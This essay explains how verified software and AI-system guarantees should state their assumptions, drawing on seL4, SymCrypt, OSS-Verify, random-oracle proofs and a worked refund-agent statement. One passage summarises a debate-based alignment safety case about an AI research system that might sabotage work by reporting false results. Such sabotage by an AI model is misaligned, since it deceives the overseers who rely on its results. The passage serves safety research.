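The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, publish the assumptions behind their proofs for readers who know nothing about formal proof. The table summarises part of seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

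| Assumption | How far anyone has checked it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct. | People have reviewed them by hand. |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state. | People have reviewed them by hand. |
| The hardware works as the model predicts. | The user has to keep it within its operating conditions. |
| Devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. | Someone must verify the drivers for these devices. |
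| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. | The developers know that this is false. |

The last row is the most instructive because it shows that when the author of a guarantee knows an assumption fails, the guarantee has to change. Listing the assumption is not enough. A program can leak a secret through the time it takes to run, and seL4's model doesn't include timing, so its developers limit the confidentiality claim to the channels in the model. The shop should likewise narrow its guarantee, because its assumption that "the classifier accepts only authorised refunds" is almost certainly false.

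The developers also admit where the proof depends on their own judgement. For one part of the argument about memory, they had to decide which conditions to prove, and the proof checker could not detect whether they had missed one. They write that readers "have to trust us".

The page leaves some work to the reader. It doesn't list the versions of seL4 that have proofs, and it cannot tell users whether their own devices meet the conditions. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a set of slides for the seL4 Foundation, warns against four mistaken inferences:

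- Someone who has downloaded seL4 has a verified kernel. In fact, only some configurations have proofs.
- A system built on a verified kernel is itself verified. Its designers still have to set it up correctly and verify its critical parts.
- Verified software has no bugs. The proofs have assumptions and a limited scope.
- "Verified" means the same thing everywhere. Some developers use the word for a proof that a program never divides by zero.

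A list of assumptions is also easier to use if it shows who can act on each item. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, separate three kinds. The operator can enforce some assumptions, such as the requirement in seL4's proof about information leaks that device interrupts stay off. Others concern what an attacker can do, which the operator can't control. The rest concern the surroundings, such as the assumption that hardware works as its manufacturer describes. Readers should look hardest at the assumptions about attackers, because an author can make a proof easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

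For the refund agent, the scope limits are conditions of the first kind, and the accuracy of the records is a condition of the third. The contract has almost no conditions of the second kind, since it lets customers write anything within the scope. However, using the measured error rate adds an assumption about attackers, because the rate holds only while fraudsters write the kind of claims the shop tested.

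### A trust section for cryptographic code

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They proved that about 16,700 lines of code compute what the published standards require and never stop with an error. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. A section of about a page sets out what readers have to trust:

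- the compiler, and the two programs that translate the code into Lean
- Lean's kernel, and two proof commands that depend on compiled code
- hand-written descriptions of some library functions and processor instructions
- the formal versions of the standards
- the programs that call the verified code, which must meet its stated conditions

Unusually, the section also covers what readers do not have to trust. This includes the proofs and all the intermediate statements, because Lean checks them. A reviewer can therefore skip most of the 237,000 lines of Lean and concentrate on the standards and the main theorems.

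The list is much more useful than a general remark about trusting "the Lean toolchain" would have been. One of the two proof commands is `native_decide`, which Trail of Bits used that same month to derive Fermat's Last Theorem from a bug. Anyone who relies on SymCrypt's proofs can see from the list that they need to check whether the bug affects them.

The section states that the proofs don't cover timing leaks. The programmers wrote the code in a style meant to prevent such leaks, and the SymCrypt team tests for them separately. The theorems concern only whether the code follows the standards, so they would still hold if somebody broke ML-KEM itself. A customer who reads "verified ML-KEM" may well expect the code to resist timing leaks and ML-KEM to be secure. The section also doesn't name anyone who will check that calling programs meet the conditions.

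### OSS-Verify and its 64 MB limit

Software libraries often come with fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that feed random data to the library to try to crash it. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, compiles each harness together with its library, and a Claude agent then proves that the resulting program never crashes. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026), reports proofs for 123 libraries and has a chapter on limitations.

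The exact claim in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without memory errors or failed checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. The project can raise the limit, but must then repeat the proof.

Other conditions probably matter more than the 64 MB limit, but they are harder to put in a headline because they aren't numbers. The proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use. When the agent found a bug, it repaired the library and proved the repaired version, so the theorem does not cover anyone who still runs the old version. The theorem also covers only what the harness does with the library.

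Lim and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a small library that reads data in pieces. Before each read, it should compare the requested length with the data that remain, but it compares it with the total length instead. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the library allows the read and continues to byte 80:

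$$40 + 40 - 64 = 16 \text{ bytes past the end}$$

The harness reads only once, which is safe, so the theorem "this harness never crashes" is true and the library still has the bug.

This example is invented, but real harnesses also have narrow coverage. Lim and colleagues examined 29 libraries and found that the harnesses used an average of 22.1% of the functions each library offers. For cJSON, a popular library for reading data files, they used 6.5%. Lim and colleagues also wrote broader harnesses, in which the input chooses the order of the calls, and these reached 89.3%. They have published the broader harnesses as challenges for others to prove, and expect the proofs to be harder.

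A more accurate short claim would therefore be about 239 test programs, not 123 libraries. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) proposes a general rule that nobody should call software "formally verified" without naming the properties. Readers could once assume the phrase referred to a serious property, because a proof took years and a researcher's reputation depended on it. AI has made proofs so easy to produce that readers can no longer assume this.

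### Naming the oracle in the theorem

When a proof depends on an idealised oracle, cryptographers name the oracle in the claim, as in "secure in the random oracle model". Other fields could adopt this practice.

The oracle stands in for a hash function, a program that turns any data into a short string of bits. In *Random Oracles are Practical* (1993), Bellare and Rogaway proposed proving schemes secure with an imaginary function that picks a fresh random answer for each new input and repeats it if the same input returns. With 256-bit answers, an attacker who tries $q$ inputs finds one that gives a particular answer with probability at most

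$$\frac{q}{2^{256}}$$

A real system replaces the random oracle with a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has proved such a bound. Readers can tell from the words "in the random oracle model" that the proof does not cover this replacement.

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure when any real hash function replaces it. Roughly, their signature scheme reveals the secret key if the message is a program that correctly predicts the hash function's answers, and otherwise works normally. An attacker can send the code of a real hash function as the message, but nobody can write such a program for a random oracle. The three disagreed about what their result meant and published separate conclusions.

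For years, people could answer that nobody would build such a scheme. That answer weakened in 2025, when Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*. The paper attacked a widely studied proof system that was used in practice to show that a computation produced a certain output.

In an interactive proof system, a verifier sends the prover random challenges. The Fiat–Shamir method, from 1986, replaces these with challenges computed by hashing the prover's earlier messages. If the hash function is a random oracle, this works nearly as well as a real verifier. A cheating prover who can answer a single challenge with probability $\epsilon$ succeeds within $q$ attempts with probability at most about $q\epsilon$.

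The attack uses a computation that contains the hash function, so it can compute the challenge in advance and prepare for it. For any program and any output, the three researchers could write another program that does the same thing, together with an accepted proof that it gives the chosen output. In the practical version, the attacker must supply the program. One defence is to choose a hash function too complex for the permitted programs to compute.

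The best-known critics of cryptographers' proofs defended the random oracle. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Koblitz and Menezes objected mainly to the word "proof". They discussed a published proof for a common encryption method in which another cryptographer had found a gap seven years later. They also discussed theorems too weak to help in practice. Suppose a proof shows that breaking a scheme is at most $2^{40}$ times easier than solving a problem that takes $2^{80}$ steps. The theorem then guarantees only

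$$\frac{2^{80}}{2^{40}} = 2^{40} \text{ steps}$$

which a modern computer can manage quickly. On random oracles, however, they thought that years of purely artificial counterexamples were reassuring. They argued in 2015 that there was no evidence that needing a random oracle pointed to a real weakness, and that some attempts to avoid one had made schemes less secure.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich replied to the first paper, which had already circulated as a draft. He thought Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood theoretical cryptography, and he did not accept that a method's known failures could count in its favour. The 2025 attack supports him on that point, although most schemes with proofs in the random oracle model remain unbroken. Koblitz and Menezes were right that the word "proof" makes people expect certainty.

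The label was accurate throughout. It named the part that failed in 2025, so engineers knew which systems to review. But it doesn't indicate how closely a real hash function resembles the ideal one, and an outsider could easily take it for a technicality.

The shop should report the error rate it has measured for its classifier. Copying the cryptographers' habit and calling its agent "safe in the perfect-classifier model" would be honest but not very useful, because it would leave that rate out. Cryptographers have no error rate to report for SHA-256.

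### Safety cases

Engineers who have to combine proofs, tests and judgement often write a safety case. This is an assurance case, like the one for the travel contract, but its main claim is that a system is safe for a particular use. Aircraft makers and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades. A common notation is a diagram with the main claim at the top, broken into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Assumptions and claims that nobody has supported yet each have their own symbol. Some safety cases also list "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a step might be wrong, and what was done about each.

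An AI example is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Developers would train the system through debates between AI models in front of a judge. The argument has four main claims:

1. The system has become good at debate.
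2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during use.
4. The company uses it only where some errors are tolerable.

The argument needs the fourth claim because the second includes the word "mostly". Buhl and colleagues don't assume a perfect oracle, so they have to limit the harm one wrong answer can do, as the shop does with its daily limit. They also list the research problems that need solving before the argument could support a real system. From this list, readers can see that the argument is a plan for a safety case and which of its claims lack evidence.

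The format doesn't ensure that anybody does the analysis it calls for. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave found that the company preparing the safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", which had turned the safety case into paperwork.

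### When nobody reads the list

Murray and van Oorschot compare lists of assumptions to the fine print in an insurance policy. Few people read fine print. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand potential buyers opened the licence agreement.

seL4's experience is similar. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The second result in a search for its proofs was a page carefully explaining why they promise no such thing. The count is a rough one, since it includes any page that used these words to deny the claim.

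The computer scientist Benjamin Pierce told Murray and van Oorschot that he had spent about a week understanding seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. A buyer won't spend that long, so the most important condition has to go into the sentence that people repeat. The full list of conditions is still worth writing for the auditor. seL4's proof removed 7,500 lines of code from the auditor's work, and the list shows what is left to check.

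### Listing is not testing

In a 2013 paper, seL4's developers warned that their proof about information leaks might miss a channel if the kernel never read some part of the processor. Their example was a future version of the kernel for a new processor with extra registers. Murray and van Oorschot report that within a month of the developers writing this, Anna Lyons discovered such a channel on the processor for which they had already verified the kernel. Two programs that the kernel was supposed to keep apart could use it to signal to each other.

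The warning was correct but didn't close the channel. It described the kind of gap to look for, and the developers then began a proof to find out whether the processor had other gaps like it. Each assumption on a list should therefore come with a check, the person who carries it out and the date it last passed. If nobody has checked an assumption, the list should show that.

A harder problem is what a proof is worth when one of its assumptions fails. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that it loses all its value, but know of no way to measure what remains. Whoever states a guarantee can sometimes say in advance what would remain. In the shop, if the classifier is unsound, the guarantee about authorised refunds no longer holds but the daily limit still does. If there is a second payment route, both fail.

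### Whether short claims sell better

Sellers have commercial reasons to drop conditions. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the label "formally verified" sets a product apart and protects the manager who buys it from losing their job over the choice.

News coverage of OSS-Verify shows how much of a guarantee a headline can leave out. In the 13-word headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude's proofs "verify" 123 libraries, although the article's summary more carefully mentions security properties. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) names both the property and the test programs in ten words, and the line below the headline adds the 64 MB limit and the modelled computer. The accurate headline was therefore shorter, though harder for a general reader to understand, and nobody has compared how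 many people read each article.

In a trial reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues randomly altered health press releases before they were sent out, making some claims match the evidence more closely and adding caveats to others. Journalists covered the releases with more careful claims as often as the rest (55% in both groups). The caveats often got lost, appearing in 15% of the news stories when the release was meant to include one and 10% otherwise. The trial studied journalists rather than customers, but it gives some evidence against the idea that accuracy always reduces attention.

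Inappropriate claims about a guarantee can also hurt a seller with a reputation to protect. Andronick calls verification seL4's main advantage over its competitors and warns that such claims would damage that advantage.

### Whether such rules improve understanding

No published study seems to have tested whether readers understand a conditional safety guarantee better when its assumptions are printed beside it. In 2018, Murray and van Oorschot asked how to label verified software, and the question is still open.

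The nearest encouraging evidence comes from medicine, where Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) gave people advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Some had the usual page of fine print, and others had a "drug facts box", a one-page table showing how often each benefit and side effect occurred. With the box, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% without it. The box contained numbers that the fine print lacked, so the improvement may have come from the content as much as the layout. The result still suggests that ordinary readers can use a page of conditions and figures designed for them.

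The shop could test the draft statement by giving it to ten people who had no part in writing it and asking them whether the guarantee covers a £900 coat, what happens if the warehouse's records are wrong, and whether anyone has *proved* that the classifier is accurate. If several of them get an answer wrong, the shop should rewrite the statement.

### The refund agent's statement

Before writing the statement, the shop has to decide how large a refund the classifier may settle alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that with an imperfect check, there is a level of possible loss above which even a positive result does not justify acting. Let $p$ be the chance that a refund is unauthorised although the classifier accepted it, and let $k$ be the cost of sending it to staff. If a mistake costs the shop the whole refund, it should pay automatically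 only when the amount is below

$$\frac{k}{p}$$

Suppose staff time costs £3 per request. The limit is £2,500 with the earlier figure of 0.12% for $p$, so a maximum order of £500 is well within it. With the 1.8% that resulted from the trained agent's damage claims, the limit falls to about £167, so the shop decides to send all damage claims to staff.

The statement below follows the rules above and uses the invented audit figures.

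> **Refund agent, version 3**
>
> The shop's engineer has proved that the gate pays a refund only if the classifier or, for damage claims, a member of staff has accepted it, and that it never pays more than £2,000 in a day.
>
> Nobody has proved that the classifier is right. In an audit, it accepted none of 400 unauthorised requests for ordinary returns. This supports, at 95% confidence, a false acceptance rate below 1% per request. Customers may try three times per order, so the corresponding limit per order is 3%.
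>
> These figures cover requests in English for ordinary returns on orders under £500. They do not cover staff decisions on damage claims. They also do not show that honest customers always get their money, or that the shop's refund rules are fair.
>
> | Condition | Person responsible | Check | If it fails |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | The order records are complete and accurate. | Warehouse manager | Weekly comparison with stock and bank statements | Staff decide the affected returns. |
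> | New requests resemble those in the audit. | Head of the refund panel | 300 paid refunds rechecked each quarter | Staff decide all refunds until a new audit. |
> | Every payment goes through the gate. | Finance manager and bank | Daily comparison of payments with the gate's log | The bank freezes the account. |
> | The server runs the approved programs, and its clock is right. | Head of IT | Automatic check before each day's payments | The gate stops. |
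> | The written rules express what the shop means by "authorised". | Owner | Review of past cases | The owner accepts this risk. |
>
> If the classifier fails and nobody notices, the shop could lose about £180,000 before the next quarterly check. If payments can bypass the gate, the possible loss has no limit.
>
> The shop supplies the proof, the refund rules, the audit results and a full list of the software assumed to be correct in the proof. This statement expires when anyone changes the gate, the classifier or the rules.

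An advertisement has room for only one sentence:

> Our tests suggest that version 3 of the refund agent pays fewer than 1 in 100 unauthorised requests for ordinary returns under £500, as long as the order records are accurate and new requests resemble the ones we tested.

The phrase "our tests suggest" stops readers from mistaking a measurement for a proof. The sentence leaves out the daily limit, which the engineer did prove, because that limit holds only if every payment goes through the gate. A reader who saw only "never more than £2,000 a day" would again miss the condition.
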